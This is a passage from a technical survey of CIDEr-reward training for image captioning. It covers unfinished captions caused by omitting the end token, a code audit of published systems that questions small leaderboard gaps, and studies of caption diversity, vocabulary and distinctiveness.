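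Guo and colleagues then asked ten volunteers to compare captions from the four-word version and the ordinary SCST model, both with attention. For each of 200 random test images, the volunteers saw one caption from each model, in random order and without knowing which was which. They could prefer either caption or call the two about equal.

The repaired model won 400 of the 1,000 votes, lost 251 and tied 349, so it won 61% of the votes that expressed a preference. At least five people judged each image, and their votes are not independent. But even if all five had always agreed, the result would correspond to 80 images against 50, and chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 1% of the time.

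The preference is real but weaker than one might expect against a model that so often produced unfinished captions. If the rate of 43.7% held for these images, about 87 of the ordinary model's 200 captions had a dangling ending. Guo and colleagues do not report the votes separately for captions with and without dangling endings. Some volunteers may have preferred an unfinished caption that named the right objects to a finished one that did not, or the ordinary model may have received most of its 251 votes for complete captions.

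The repaired model also copied less from the training data. On average, 77.8% of its captions did not occur in the training set, compared with 59.3% for the ordinary SCST model. The 59.3% is surprisingly low, because almost all captions ending in "with a" should be new. If Guo and colleagues counted these captions with their endings intact, and 43.7% of the captions were of this kind, only about 28% of the finished captions were new. If they deleted the endings first, the two figures are easier to compare, but they do not say which they did.

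### Why a solved problem came back

Rennie and colleagues described the remedy no later than November 2017, when they last revised their paper. Guo and colleagues cite that paper and label their ordinary SCST models with its name, but they do not discuss whether their reward counted the end token. They present the unfinished endings as a drawback of CIDEr training that other researchers had often overlooked.

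Their programs were based on Luo's public implementation of SCST, which makes the omission harder to explain, because even an early copy of that implementation contains the fix. The copy is in *Medical Image Caption*, a code repository that adapts the implementation to medical images, and it runs on PyTorch 0.2, a 2017 version of the machine-learning software.

In this code, every word has a number and the end token is 0. Before calculating the reward, the program turns the sampled caption, the greedy caption and the references into strings of numbers, each up to and including the first 0, so CIDEr-D treats the end token as one more word. A separate script adds the token to every reference before calculating the idf weights. The training loss also covers the step at which the model emits the end token.

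References of 16 or more words are an exception, because the program keeps only the first 16 words and leaves no place for a 0 at the end. Few COCO captions are that long, so these references could hardly cause dangling endings in nearly half of the output.

Anyone who ran the code in *Medical Image Caption* unchanged would therefore have counted the end token. Guo and colleagues may have started from a still earlier version, or they may have lost the token when they adapted the code. They rewrote at least the sampling step to run it on graphics processors. Their results are consistent with a reward that omitted the token. Hu and colleagues found that such a reward lets a model raise its score with trivial sentence fragments. But the captions alone don't prove that the reward program omitted the token.

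If the inference is right, the rates of 43.7% and 46.4% apply to SCST without the end token, not to the version Rennie and colleagues recommended.

### The same fault in video captioning

Phan, Henter and colleagues (2017) found the problem outside COCO in *Consensus-based Sequence Training for Video Captioning*. They used MSR-VTT, a collection of 10,000 short videos with 20 human captions each. Their models trained with CIDEr as the reward produced captions such as "a woman is talking to a", "a woman is talking about a" and "a girl is applying makeup to her".

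The last example shows that unfinished captions can end in words other than "a". Phan and colleagues suspected that the models had trouble predicting where to stop, while word pairs such as "to her" affected the reward because they were common in the references. They followed the advice of Rennie and colleagues and added the end token to the references when calculating CIDEr. They write that this "substantially prevents" the unfinished captions, a more cautious claim than "completely resolved". They give no counts either.

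Their experiments also include a form of CIDEr training in which the model cannot learn from its own fragments. The model still learns to predict human captions word by word, but each caption counts in proportion to its CIDEr score against the other captions of the same video, so a typical caption has much more influence than an odd or garbled one. For one video of a singer, the highest-scoring human caption got 261.9 and a badly misspelled one got 4.9.

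This weighting alone raised CIDEr from 47.3 to 49.7, and BLEU, METEOR and ROUGE-L rose as well. Every training sentence came from a person, so the gain must come from favouring typical captions. Phan and colleagues then trained the model further with reinforcement learning on its own samples, using the average score of the human captions as the baseline. CIDEr rose another 3.9 points to 53.6, but the other three metrics fell, with BLEU dropping from 44.1 to 41.9.

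## An audit of published captioning code

Rennie and colleagues had warned by 2017 that the reward must count the end token, yet many later captioning programs left it out. Hu and colleagues measured how much the omission raises a model's score, then checked the code of 25 captioning systems. Their results make it hard to trust small differences between published CIDEr scores.

### Four ways to handle the token

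A program can include or omit the end token at two points: when it calculates the idf weights and when it scores a sampled caption. This gives four combinations, and Hu and colleagues describe the outcome of each:

| | Idf weights include the token | Idf weights omit the token |
|---|---|---|
| Reward counts the token | baseline score, no dangling endings | lower score, dangling endings |
| Reward omits the token | lower score, dangling endings | higher score, dangling endings |

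Most popular programs either include the token at both points or omit it at both, so the detailed experiments cover only those two versions. There are no figures for versions that include it at only one.

If the code includes the end-of-sentence token when computing the reward but not when computing document frequencies, every n-gram containing that token has no recorded document frequency and gets the maximum weight. A normal ending then gets the same weight as a broken one, which removes the special penalty for stopping after "a".

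The opposite mixture is harder to explain. Adding the token to the idf calculation creates new n-grams but doesn't change the weights of existing ones. A reward that omits the token should therefore be the same whether or not the idf calculation includes it, so the two cells in the bottom row should match. The reported difference may be due to chance or to some other detail of the code.

### Eight training runs

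For the main comparison, Hu and colleagues trained a three-layer transformer on the Karpathy split, with 8 passes through the data for cross-entropy training and 20 for SCST. They did this with four random seeds. From each cross-entropy model they ran SCST twice, once with the token and once without, so that only the treatment of the token differed. These are the CIDEr-D scores on the test split:

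| Seed | Token counted | Token omitted | Share of dangling endings when omitted | Token omitted, endings deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128.4 | 131.2 | 48.3% | 127.8 |
| 2 | 129.0 | 130.9 | 49.3% | 127.4 |
| 3 | 129.0 | 131.0 | 50.3% | 127.5 |
| 4 | 129.1 | 130.7 | 50.4% | 126.8 |
| Average | 128.9 | 130.9 | 49.6% | 127.3 |

The lowest score without the token was higher than the highest score with it, so random variation between runs is unlikely to explain the difference. On the validation images, scores were 2.0 to 4.3 points higher without the token. An ensemble of the four models had the same problem. Without the token, it scored 1.9 points higher and left 50.2% of its captions unfinished.

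Deleting the endings lowered the average by 3.6 points, but training with the token from the start lowered it by only 2.0. A model that cannot raise its score with fragments evidently learns other ways to match the references, such as finishing the phrase. The deletion test by Guo and colleagues therefore probably overstated the role of the endings too.

The trimmed captions also scored 1.6 points below those of the models trained with the token, so the two useless words are not the only harm from omitting it. Some captions probably lose a correct final detail, because the model has learned to stop where it could have named the place or object.

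About 90% of the fragments ended in "a", and the rest ended in words such as "in", "of", "the" and "with". Hu and colleagues also counted captions ending in "on", which can be acceptable English but mostly appeared in odd phrases such as "a street with a bus on". The share of fragments rose towards one half during training, and the researchers saw no rule that predicted which captions would get one. The formula suggests that fragments should be more common where the next noun is hard to guess, but the researchers did not test this.

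### What 25 systems did

About half of the captions from a model trained without the token are complete, so readers can't tell from a few good examples in a paper whether its model was trained with the token. Hu and colleagues therefore looked for the published code of a sample of works from 2018 to 2022. The code for 12 works counted the token, and the code for 8 omitted it from both the idf weights and the reward. They could not find code for the other 5.

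Systems that counted the token include Up-Down (2018), AoANet (2019), X-Transformer (2020) and OFA (2022). Those that omitted it include the Meshed-Memory Transformer (2020), DLCT and RSTNet (2021), and CaMEL and GRIT (2022). GCN-LSTM (2018) is one of the systems without available code.

All eight confirmed omissions date from 2020 or later. Of the 17 works from those years, 8 omitted the token, 8 counted it and 1 had no code. The omission probably spread through reuse, since new captioning projects often start from an older project's code. The audit lists the same repository, at the same version, for both DLCT and another 2021 system called GET.

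These counts are not a reliable estimate for the whole field, because the sample is small and the researchers do not explain how they chose it. Inspecting code can also mislead, because a public repository may differ from the program that produced the published score. The criteria for the two groups also differ slightly. The researchers could place a system in the first group without checking its reward code if its developers had released all their captions for the test or validation images.

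Some scores on the list may not come from CIDEr training. BLIP, a model pretrained on a large collection of images and text, probably scored 136.7 with cross-entropy training alone. If so, the way the reward treats the token did not affect that score, and BLIP belongs in neither group.

### Gaps smaller than the gain

Hu and colleagues then trained three open projects that had counted the token, both with the token counted and with it left out. Leaving it out raised the CIDEr-D score on the test split by 3.4 points for AoANet, 1.7 for X-Transformer and 1.6 for ExpansionNet, their own system. The gains on the validation images were 4.1, 2.2 and 2.7.

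Successive captioning systems often differ by less than that. The following published scores, all for single models on the Karpathy test split, come from the audit:

| System | Year | End token | CIDEr-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| AoANet | 2019 | counted | 129.8 |
| Meshed-Memory Transformer | 2020 | omitted | 131.2 |
| X-Transformer | 2020 | counted | 132.8 |
| DLCT | 2021 | omitted | 133.8 |
| RSTNet | 2021 | omitted | 135.6 |
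| PureT | 2022 | counted | 138.2 |

The Meshed-Memory Transformer leads AoANet by 1.4 points, but AoANet gained 3.4 points when the researchers dropped the token. DLCT leads X-Transformer by 1.0 point, but X-Transformer gained 1.7 from the same change. If all four models had handled the token the same way, the order within each pair might well have been reversed.

Omitting the token can also hide a year of progress between models. When Hu and colleagues trained both AoANet and X-Transformer with the token, X-Transformer scored 4.2 points higher on the test split. AoANet trained without the token came within 0.8 points of that X-Transformer score, and on the validation images it scored slightly higher than X-Transformer, 130.3 against 130.1.

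Readers cannot correct the published table by subtracting two points from every system that omitted the token, because the gain varied too much between models. Larger differences are more reliable, such as the one between Up-Down's score of 120.1 in 2018 and OFA's 154.9 in 2022. The audit found that both systems counted the token. Comparisons within one project are also more reliable if all versions of the model use the same reward program.

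The omission also creates a bad incentive. Researchers who know about it have to choose between a less competitive score and captions that break off. Those who don't know, especially newcomers, may build on whichever code scores highest and inherit the fault.

### A label for published scores

Established systems use both versions, so Hu and colleagues did not declare either one correct. They proposed that researchers print a short signature, generated by a Python library called SacreEOS, next to their results. They took the idea from SacreBLEU, a similar tool for reporting BLEU scores in machine translation.

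The signature shows whether training counted the end token and how the program set up the idf weights. It also gives the reward metric and its settings, the type of baseline, the number of captions sampled per image and the library version. Researchers with an existing system can create a signature by answering a few questions. For a new system, the library can calculate the SCST loss itself, check that the captions end correctly and produce the signature automatically.

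The *SacreEOS* documentation includes a demonstration that trains a small model with and without the token. The expected result is no dangling endings with the token and 531 without it, although the numbers can vary because the training sample is small.

A signature helps only if it is accurate, and the library cannot check answers that people enter by hand. The library also has labels for only two versions, with the token in both calculations or in neither, so the mixed versions have no label. Readers can learn from signatures that two scores are not comparable, but not what either score would have been under the other version. To find that out, someone has to retrain the model or at least publish all of its captions.

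### CIDEr training in 2025 and 2026

CIDEr is still used as a training reward. *Machine Intelligence that Understands Visual and Linguistic Information and Interacts with Humans* (2026) describes cross-entropy training followed by CIDEr-D optimization as standard practice in captioning. Two recent papers that train on COCO with a CIDEr reward still neither explain how they treat the end token nor give a SacreEOS signature.

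One is by Liang (2025), in *Group Relative Policy Optimization for Image Captioning*, who kept CIDEr as the reward but replaced SCST with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The company DeepSeek developed this method for training language models. In Liang's version, the model writes five captions for each image, and the update for caption $i$ depends on

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_5)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_5)},$$

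where $r_i$ is its CIDEr score. A caption becomes more probable if it beats the average of its group. GRPO also limits the size of each update and penalizes the model for moving too far from a reference model.

Liang's small captioning model used a one-layer transformer to generate captions. It scored 84.3 on CIDEr after cross-entropy training, 97.6 after SCST and 100.0 after GRPO. GRPO needed 5 passes through the data, compared with 20 for SCST, but sampled more captions per image.

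Changing the training method does not remove the incentive to stop after "on a". If the reward omits the end token, an unfinished caption can still score higher than the other four in its group. The penalty for moving away from the reference model might slow the spread of such captions if the reference is the cross-entropy model, which would hardly ever stop there. Liang reports only scores, with no sample captions, so readers cannot tell whether this happened. GRPO's lead of 2.4 points is about as large as the average effect of omitting the token. If both methods used the same reward program, as seems likely, an omission would have raised both scores, but not necessarily by the same amount.

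The ranking problem persists in the other paper, *Dual-Stream Collaborative Transformer for Image Captioning* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which reports a CIDEr score of 137.6 for its system and names DIFNet, at 136.2, as the previous best. The 1.4-point gap is smaller than any of the test-split gains Hu and colleagues found when they switched the reward in the three open projects. The paper's comparison table also lists AoANet and X-Transformer beside the Meshed-Memory Transformer, DLCT and RSTNet, with no note that the two groups were trained with different rewards.

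Wan and colleagues print six complete captions from their system, but chosen examples are weak evidence because a faulty model can still produce intact captions half the time. Their comparison with their own baseline, which scored 131.7, is more informative than the one with DIFNet. The 5.9-point difference is much larger than the usual effect of the token, and their system and baseline probably share a reward program.

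CIDEr rewards are also used to train models that describe what has changed between two satellite images of the same place. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) do specify in *MGRL-RSCC* that they remove the token before calculating the reward. Their system combines CIDEr and BLEU with rewards for correctly reporting whether anything changed and for mentioning the right details.

Other parts of this method may prevent dangling endings. The training loss still includes some cross-entropy, and at each step the model samples only from the three most probable tokens. Training could therefore reinforce a caption ending in "a" only if the end token were among the three most probable tokens after "a". Guo and colleagues eliminated dangling endings with a similar restriction on sampling, without changing the reward.

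*HIMEC* (Ashraf, Ashraf and colleagues, 2026) works on the same task with a reward modelled on CIDEr-D. It describes the reward as counting n-grams of "model-vocabulary tokens", which may or may not include the end token. It estimates the idf weights from the current batch of eight image pairs instead of the whole training set. Under the usual formula, an unseen ending then weighs at most log 8, or 2.1, the same as any n-gram that occurs in the references of just one pair in the batch. Even if the reward counts the end token, it probably discourages broken endings less than it would with weights from the full training set.

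Ashraf and colleagues are more careful about rankings than most. Their system's CIDEr score of 142.8 is within a point of the best published results they cite, but they don't rank it because research groups calculate scores differently.

Some newer work gives CIDEr a smaller role or avoids it. In *A Glance Is All You Need* (2026), CIDEr is one of three terms in the reward for a comparison system, alongside a judge model's rating and a measure of how well the caption matches the image. *CapRL* (2025) argues that rewards based on a reference answer, such as BLEU and ROUGE, are of limited use for long, complex captions. Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva address the opposite problem with the end token, which is that supervised training on short captions makes models stop too early. They use sequence training to gradually reduce the model's bias towards the token and get longer descriptions.

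## Measurements of the captions: diversity, vocabulary and distinctiveness

Counting the end token gives complete sentences, but captions still become more alike under CIDEr training. Researchers have measured this in three ways. Diversity is how much a model's captions for the same image differ from each other. Vocabulary is the number of different words a model uses across a whole test set. Distinctiveness is how well a caption identifies its own image, usually measured by a retrieval score. A separate model, trained to match captions with pictures, ranks all the test images by how well they fit each caption. R@1 is the percentage of captions whose own image ranks first, and R@5 and R@10 are the percentages whose image ranks in the top five or ten.

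A model can score high on one of diversity, vocabulary and distinctiveness and low on another. If it always writes the same precise caption for a given picture, its captions have no diversity, but they may still draw on a large vocabulary and be very distinctive. Captions that reshuffle a few stock phrases may look diverse without describing anything specific to each picture.

### Self-CIDEr, a score for variety

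Wang and Chan (2019), in *Describing like Humans*, built a diversity score out of CIDEr itself. A model writes $m$ captions for one image, and CIDEr compares them with one another instead of with human references. The similarities form an $m \times m$ matrix $K$, in which 1 means a perfect match. If all the captions are identical, only one eigenvalue of this matrix is above zero. If they share nothing, all the eigenvalues are equal. With $\lambda_1$ as the largest eigenvalue, the score is

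$$\text{div} = -\log_m r, \qquad r = \frac{\sqrt{\lambda_1}}{\sum_{i=1}^{m} \sqrt{\lambda_i}}.$$

It runs from 0 for identical captions to 1 for captions with nothing in common.

Suppose a model writes "two zebras in a field" twice and "striped animals eating grass" once. The third caption shares no words with the others, so

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

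which has eigenvalues 2, 1 and 0. The ratio $r$ is 1.41 / 2.41, or 0.59, and the diversity score is 0.49.

Wang and Chan compared their score, Self-CIDEr, with human ratings. For each of 100 images, three workers rated the diversity of nine sets of captions. Self-CIDEr had a correlation of 0.62 with their average ratings, slightly higher than the 0.59 of an older measure based on BLEU.

Like CIDEr, the diversity score does not account for synonyms. Wang and Chan give the example of "a group of people are playing football on a grass covered field" and "a couple of boys are playing soccer on a grass covered field". They treat the two captions as expressing the same concept, yet the similarity is only 0.26. A model that wrote just these two captions would get a diversity score of 0.82. Wrong captions can also get a high diversity score, so Wang and Chan always report diversity together with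 accuracy, which they define as the average CIDEr score of the whole set.

### Cross-entropy, CIDEr and retrieval rewards

Wang and Chan sampled ten captions for each of 5,000 COCO test images from several versions of the same models. Models trained only with cross-entropy nearly always wrote completely different captions for the same image. After training with the CIDEr reward, the captions for an image were almost always the same, and the vocabulary had shrunk drastically. A third version added a retrieval reward, which rewards captions that let a retrieval model find the right image. When this reward was weighted five or ten times as heavily as CIDEr, the models used a larger vocabulary and wrote more varied captions than with CIDEr alone.

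Two of the cross-entropy models scored higher than people on Self-CIDEr, which measures diversity, but captions sampled from such models were often clumsy or off-topic. Wang and Chan explain that cross-entropy training spreads probability over many words, so sampling picks some wrong ones. The CIDEr reward suppresses words that do not help the score, which removes many errors but also much of the variation.

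They therefore tried training on both at once, adding the CIDEr reward to the cross-entropy loss with a weight between 0 and 20. Higher weights made the captions more accurate but less diverse, and a weight of 5 gave the best balance. This compromise seems to sacrifice little accuracy when only one caption per image is needed. *Towards Diverse and Accurate Image Captions via Reinforcing Determinantal Point Process* (Wang and Chan, 2019), published later the same year, reports that the models' best single captions scored 117.2, 117.4 and 117.3 on CIDEr with weights of 5, 10 and 20.

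### How sharply the probabilities narrow

Rennie and colleagues had already published numbers that show why sampled captions repeat. Their appendix lists the five best captions for several pictures, each with the average log-probability of its words. For a picture of a bird over water, their group of four attention models gave the same best caption before and after SCST, "a white bird flying over a body of water". The average log-probability of its words was −0.455 after cross-entropy training and −0.025 after SCST, so the typical probability of a word rose from 0.63 to 0.98.

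The change is much larger for the whole sentence. Over nine words and the end token, SCST raises the caption's probability from about 1% to 78%. The five listed captions together have about 2% of the probability before SCST and 99.9% after it. These figures assume that the averages include the end token, because otherwise the five probabilities after SCST would add up to more than 1. About eight in ten captions sampled from the SCST models for this picture would be the same sentence.

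That picture was easy. For a harder one, of a boat in an unusual place, the typical word probability of the best caption rose from 0.29 to 0.82, but the probability of the whole caption was still only about 10%. Training also raised the models' confidence in wrong captions. For a picture of a red car in the water, the caption from a group of simpler models without attention changed from "a person on a boat in the water", at 0.43 per word, to "a man riding a boat in the water", at 0.88.

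The effect of beam search is another sign of the narrowing. It added 3.1 points to the CIDEr score of one cross-entropy model, but nothing to the same model's score after SCST. Beam search helps little when a model strongly favors one next word at nearly every step.

### Can a higher temperature restore the variety?

If CIDEr training only sharpened the word probabilities, a higher sampling temperature could easily undo it. Sampling at temperature $T$ means dividing the model's raw score for each word by $T$ before converting the scores to probabilities. If three words have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a temperature of 2 changes them to about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19, and a temperature of 0.5 to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. A CIDEr-trained model at a high temperature might then behave like a cross-entropy model at a lower one, and both would lie on the same curve of accuracy against diversity.

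Luo and Shakhnarovich (2020), in *Analysis of diversity-accuracy tradeoff in image captioning*, found that the CIDEr-trained model has a worse tradeoff between diversity and accuracy than the cross-entropy model. They generated five captions per image at many temperatures. Raising the temperature made the CIDEr-trained model's captions more diverse, and lowering it made the cross-entropy model's captions more accurate. But the cross-entropy model produced better sets of captions in every setting they compared, including plain sampling, sampling from only the most probable words, beam search, and a form of beam search that forces the captions to differ.

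Besides Self-CIDEr, their comparison used the CIDEr score of the best caption in each set and a new score called AllSPICE. AllSPICE merges the objects, attributes and relations from all five captions and compares them with those in the references. Repeating a detail does not raise the score, a new correct detail can raise it, and a wrong one lowers it, so a model cannot do well by writing captions that are varied but wrong.

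Luo (2021) suggests in a later thesis, *Goal-Driven Text Descriptions for Images*, that CIDEr training makes the top few words dominant and the ranking of the rest less reliable. At a high temperature, the model then draws more of its words from those less reliably ranked ones. This explanation fits the finding that limiting the CIDEr-trained model to its most probable words improved its captions at a given level of diversity, though they remained worse than those of the cross-entropy model.

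These findings concern sets of captions. When a model produces a single caption per image, CIDEr training still gives higher CIDEr scores than cross-entropy training. In Luo's experiments with beam search, the attention model scored 110.9 on CIDEr after cross-entropy training and 121.1 after CIDEr training. Someone who needs only one caption, and accepts CIDEr as the measure of its quality, has no reason to prefer the cross-entropy model.

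Temperature also has a large effect on vocabulary. Luo and Shakhnarovich trained a simple cross-entropy model whose captions contained 1,219 different words at a temperature of 0.33 and 4,875 at a temperature of 1, while its SPICE score fell from 18.7 to 14.4. Vocabulary counts are therefore comparable only when the captions come from the same decoding method.

### One caption for four pictures

Honda, Watanabe and Matsumoto (2022), in *Switching to Discriminative Image Captioning by Relieving a Bottleneck of Reinforcement Learning*, kept the decoding method fixed and counted words. They show four different COCO images that a CIDEr-trained Transformer captioned identically. The caption missed details such as "tied" and "docked", which the model never used in the evaluation.

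Across the 5,000 test images, this model used 753 of the 9,487 words in its vocabulary. It wrote 3,433 different captions, so at least 1,567 images received a caption also given to another image. Dangling endings are unlikely to have affected these figures, because the model came from Luo's public implementation, an early copy of which already counted the end token, and human raters gave its captions an average of 4.83 out of 5 for fluency.

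Honda and colleagues also trained the same kinds of model with cross-entropy only. All the captions in this table come from beam search. Att2in is one of the attention models of Rennie and colleagues, and Up-Down is the 2018 system from the code audit:

| Model | Training | Words used | R@1 | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Att2in | cross-entropy only | 689 | 19.0 | 110.7 |
| Att2in | with CIDEr reward | 445 | 16.3 | 117.4 |
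| Up-Down | cross-entropy only | 878 | 21.8 | 109.2 |
| Up-Down | with CIDEr reward | 577 | 21.1 | 122.7 |
| Transformer | cross-entropy only | 935 | 26.5 | 112.2 |
| Transformer | with CIDEr reward | 753 | 26.6 | 127.7 |

The models trained with CIDEr used between 19% and 35% fewer different words than the cross-entropy models, which already used few. The cross-entropy Transformer left more than 8,500 words of its vocabulary unused, and the CIDEr-trained one left only 182 more unused. Not all of these words would have suited the pictures, but searching for the most probable sentence evidently avoids rare words even without reinforcement learning.

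The effect on distinctiveness is smaller and less consistent. CIDEr training lowered R@1 by 2.7 points for Att2in and 0.7 for Up-Down, and left it practically unchanged for the Transformer. *Compare and Reweight* (2020) reports that its baseline models had worse retrieval scores after SCST than after cross-entropy training, so Honda and colleagues' Transformer may be an exception.

In an experiment that Luo describes, CIDEr training made little difference to how well people could match captions to images. Workers saw a caption with two similar images and had to choose the one it described. At least four of five workers chose correctly for 54.6% of the pairs when the attention model had only cross-entropy training, and for 51.3% when it had CIDEr training. For a simpler model, the figures were 50.3% and 50.6%. With 300 pairs, differences this small could easily be chance. Captions written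 by people reached 82.4% on another set of pairs, a much larger difference than the one between training methods.

SPICE can score colours, sizes, numbers and objects separately. Luo found that CIDEr training lowered the attention model's colour score from 11.8 to 7.2 and its size score from 3.7 to 2.4, but raised its scores for objects and numbers. The drops fit the analysis of the formula, in which averaging over references discourages adjectives that only some people would use. The number of different captions for 5,000 validation images also fell, from 2,982 to 2,640.

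### Retraining only the output layer

Honda and colleagues brought rare words back by retraining only the last layer of a CIDEr-trained model. This layer turns the model's internal summary of the image and the preceding words into a raw score for each word in the vocabulary. They trained it on human captions with the cross-entropy loss, for a single pass through the data. This took about ten minutes on one graphics processor, while SCST for the Transformer had taken about 81 hours.

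Changing only the output layer of the CIDEr-trained Transformer raised its vocabulary from 753 to 1,458 words and its R@1 from 26.6 to 30.6, while its CIDEr score fell from 127.7 to 118.7. The rest of the network must therefore still have carried information about details missing from the earlier captions. The adjusted model also did better than the cross-entropy Transformer on all three measures, so CIDEr training seems to have helped the network learn about images but skewed its choice of words.

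Some of the improvement may have come from the extra training itself rather than from undoing the effect of reinforcement learning. An extra pass over human captions that adjusts only the output layer might also help a model that was never trained to optimize CIDEr. Testing this would require giving the cross-entropy Transformer the same extra pass.

The drop in CIDEr varied between models. Att2in lost only 2.0 points while its vocabulary nearly doubled, from 445 to 880 words. VinVL, a stronger system pretrained on a large collection of images and text, lost 14.9 points as its vocabulary grew from 1,126 to 1,834 words and R@1 rose from 36.1 to 39.2.

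Honda and colleagues attribute the lower scores to correct words that are missing from the references. They give examples from a second version of the method, which concentrates the extra training on words that the CIDEr-trained model predicted with low confidence. For one picture, the original Transformer produced "a person flying a kite in the ocean", which scored 60.2. The second version produced "a man kiteboarding on top of a body of water", which scored 3.5. The second caption was the better description, but none of the five references used its rarer words.

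With this weighted version, the Transformer used 1,776 words and reached an R@1 of 32.5, but its CIDEr score dropped to 103.1, which is lower than with cross-entropy training alone. It is also the version that Honda and colleagues tested on people. Five workers rated the captions for each of 50 test images on five-point scales. For distinctiveness, they compared each caption with the original Transformer's, which counted as 3. The results were:

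| | Distinctiveness | Correctness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIDEr-trained Transformer | 3.00 | 4.42 | 4.83 |
| After weighted fine-tuning | 3.34 | 4.45 | 4.84 |

The gain in distinctiveness is modest but statistically significant. CIDEr fell by nearly 25 points with no visible loss of correctness or fluency, although 50 images are too few to rule out a small loss. Nobody rated the simpler version with 1,458 words, but it changed the captions less, so its captions are probably no less correct or fluent.

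The weighted version sometimes used "animal" where the original had "sheep", and "furniture" where it had "couch". The method favours "animal" and "furniture" because they are less common in COCO captions, even though they are less specific.

### Does a larger vocabulary make captions distinctive?

Honda and colleagues conclude that limited vocabulary is the main reason for the low distinctiveness of CIDEr-trained models. Their fine-tuning results support this, since vocabulary and distinctiveness both rose in all the CIDEr-trained models discussed above. Some of their other results fit this conclusion less well.

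The cross-entropy Transformer had a 24% larger vocabulary than the CIDEr-trained one, yet their retrieval scores were almost equal. In another pair of Transformers, with a different image encoder, the CIDEr-trained model used only 691 different words, compared with 1,174 for the cross-entropy model, but had a slightly higher R@1 (27.1 vs. 26.2). Random sampling from the original CIDEr-trained Transformer raised its vocabulary from 753 to 1,053 words, but its R@1 only from 26.6 to 26.9.

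Extra words help only if the model uses them for the right images. Sampling adds words more or less at random, and a cross-entropy model may use more words but describe the image less accurately. Retraining the output layer on human captions teaches the model which rare words go with which images. This is probably why retraining improved retrieval more.

Captions can also become distinctive by getting longer. Honda and colleagues tested a Transformer that other researchers had trained with a reward combining a grammar score and a score from CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches an image. Its vocabulary was 952 words, smaller than that of the comparable cross-entropy model, but its R@1 was 44.2. Its captions averaged 13.0 words, compared with 9.5 with the CIDEr reward.

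### Is the reward or the training method to blame?

Honda and colleagues attribute the smaller vocabulary to reinforcement learning itself. SCST can reward a word only if the model samples it, and after cross-entropy training the model mostly samples frequent words. These words then become more probable and rare words less so, which means the model samples rare words even less. When Honda and colleagues sampled captions for the training images, the most frequent words made up a clearly larger share of the CIDEr-trained Transformer's captions than of the cross-entropy model's or human-written ones.

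This mechanism comes from research on machine translation. Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, ran simulations in which a model chose one word from about 30,000. In one simulation, every word earned the same reward, yet the probabilities became more concentrated after a single update. Their average entropy, a measure of how spread out they are, fell from 2.9 to 2.85. This happens because each update raises the probability of the word the model has just sampled, which is usually one that was already likely.

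In another simulation, one word had twice the reward of the other likely candidates, but it became the most probable word within 100,000 steps only if it started as the second most probable. Choshen and colleagues also trained a real German–English translation system with a reward based on BLEU. Its average entropy fell from 3.45 to 2.82, while its BLEU score rose only from 30.31 to 30.73.

*Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) confirmed part of this. A constant reward again made the probabilities more concentrated, but it raised BLEU by an average of only 0.09 at best. The concentration can therefore occur without an informative reward, but it does not explain why scores improve.

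The constant-reward result does not apply directly to SCST. SCST uses the greedy caption's reward as the baseline, so equal rewards would always cancel out and the model would not change. Any narrowing under SCST must therefore involve differences in reward.

The training method can still contribute to the loss of diversity. Rennie and colleagues report that most sampled captions at first score well below the greedy caption. SCST then lowers the probability of the sampled words and raises the logits of the alternatives in proportion to their current probability, so the most likely alternative gains the most. But this happens because CIDEr gives the sampled captions lower scores. If the reward favoured unusual words, more of the unusual samples would beat the greedy caption and become more likely.

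Wang and Chan blame the CIDEr reward, which they think encourages common words and phrases. Their best evidence is that the vocabulary grew when they added a retrieval reward under the same kind of training. Luo found a similar effect on the number of different captions. For 5,000 images, the model trained with CIDEr alone produced 2,640 different captions, and the one with a strong retrieval reward added produced 4,471. The cross-entropy model produced 2,982.

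These results show that a model can learn from its own samples without producing fewer different captions. Sampling may still have a narrowing effect that a reward for distinctive captions is strong enough to overcome.

The same limit applies to the method in the later paper by Wang and Chan, which rewards sets of sampled captions. For two captions with CIDEr scores $q_1$ and $q_2$ and a similarity of $s$ to each other, the quantity to maximize is based on

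$$q_1^2 \, q_2^2 \, (1 - s^2),$$

which is zero if the captions are identical. This roughly doubled the Self-CIDEr score compared with ordinary SCST, from 0.2 to 0.4, and accuracy rose slightly. The model still learned from its own samples, so judging captions one at a time must be part of the problem.

The Transformer with the CLIP reward allows a rough comparison of the two explanations. It used 952 different words, compared with 1,174 for the cross-entropy version and 691 for the CIDEr version, so replacing CIDEr recovered about half of the lost vocabulary. The rest stayed lost even though the captions were longer and had more room for different words, which suggests that something other than CIDEr also reduces the vocabulary. The cause might be the sampling, as Honda and colleagues believe, or the CLIP and grammar rewards might also favour certain words.

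A larger vocabulary can go with a higher CIDEr score, which is another argument against blaming only the reward. Honda and colleagues reported that the ordinary CIDEr-trained Transformer used 753 words and scored 127.7 on CIDEr. They also tested two Transformers whose training gave some reference captions more weight than others. One used 837 words and scored 128.2, and the other used 876 words and scored 129.1. The differences in score are small and come from single runs, but they suggest that SCST left the model with a smaller vocabulary than a high CIDEr score requires.

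*On Distinctive Image Captioning via Comparing and Reweighting* (2022) asks why CIDEr training avoids distinctive words if they can raise the score. It speculates that the model gets stuck in a solution that uses only frequent words. One suggested cause is that weighting the references equally favours words that fit all of them. The other is that regularization, which pushes a network to stay simple during training, could favour a smaller vocabulary. The experiments described here do not test the effect of regularization.

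Shi, Li and Wang (2021), in *Partial Off-policy Learning*, show that the diversity of a model's captions falls steadily during SCST. They argue that a caption with a high reward becomes more likely, so the model samples it again and training reinforces it further. They also blame the reward itself, because CIDEr averages over references. To address both problems, they take the captions for about a tenth of the training images from a frozen copy of the model as it was before reinforcement learning, and they base the reward on the closest single reference. The resulting captions were closer to human captions in diversity and accuracy than those of the other systems they compared, but this result does not show how much each change contributed.

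A cleaner test would apply the CIDEr reward without training the model on its own samples. Phan and colleagues did this with a video captioning model when they weighted human captions by their CIDEr scores. If an image captioning model trained this way used as few distinct words as one trained with SCST, the reward would be enough to explain the smaller vocabulary.

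## Human ratings and checks for invented objects

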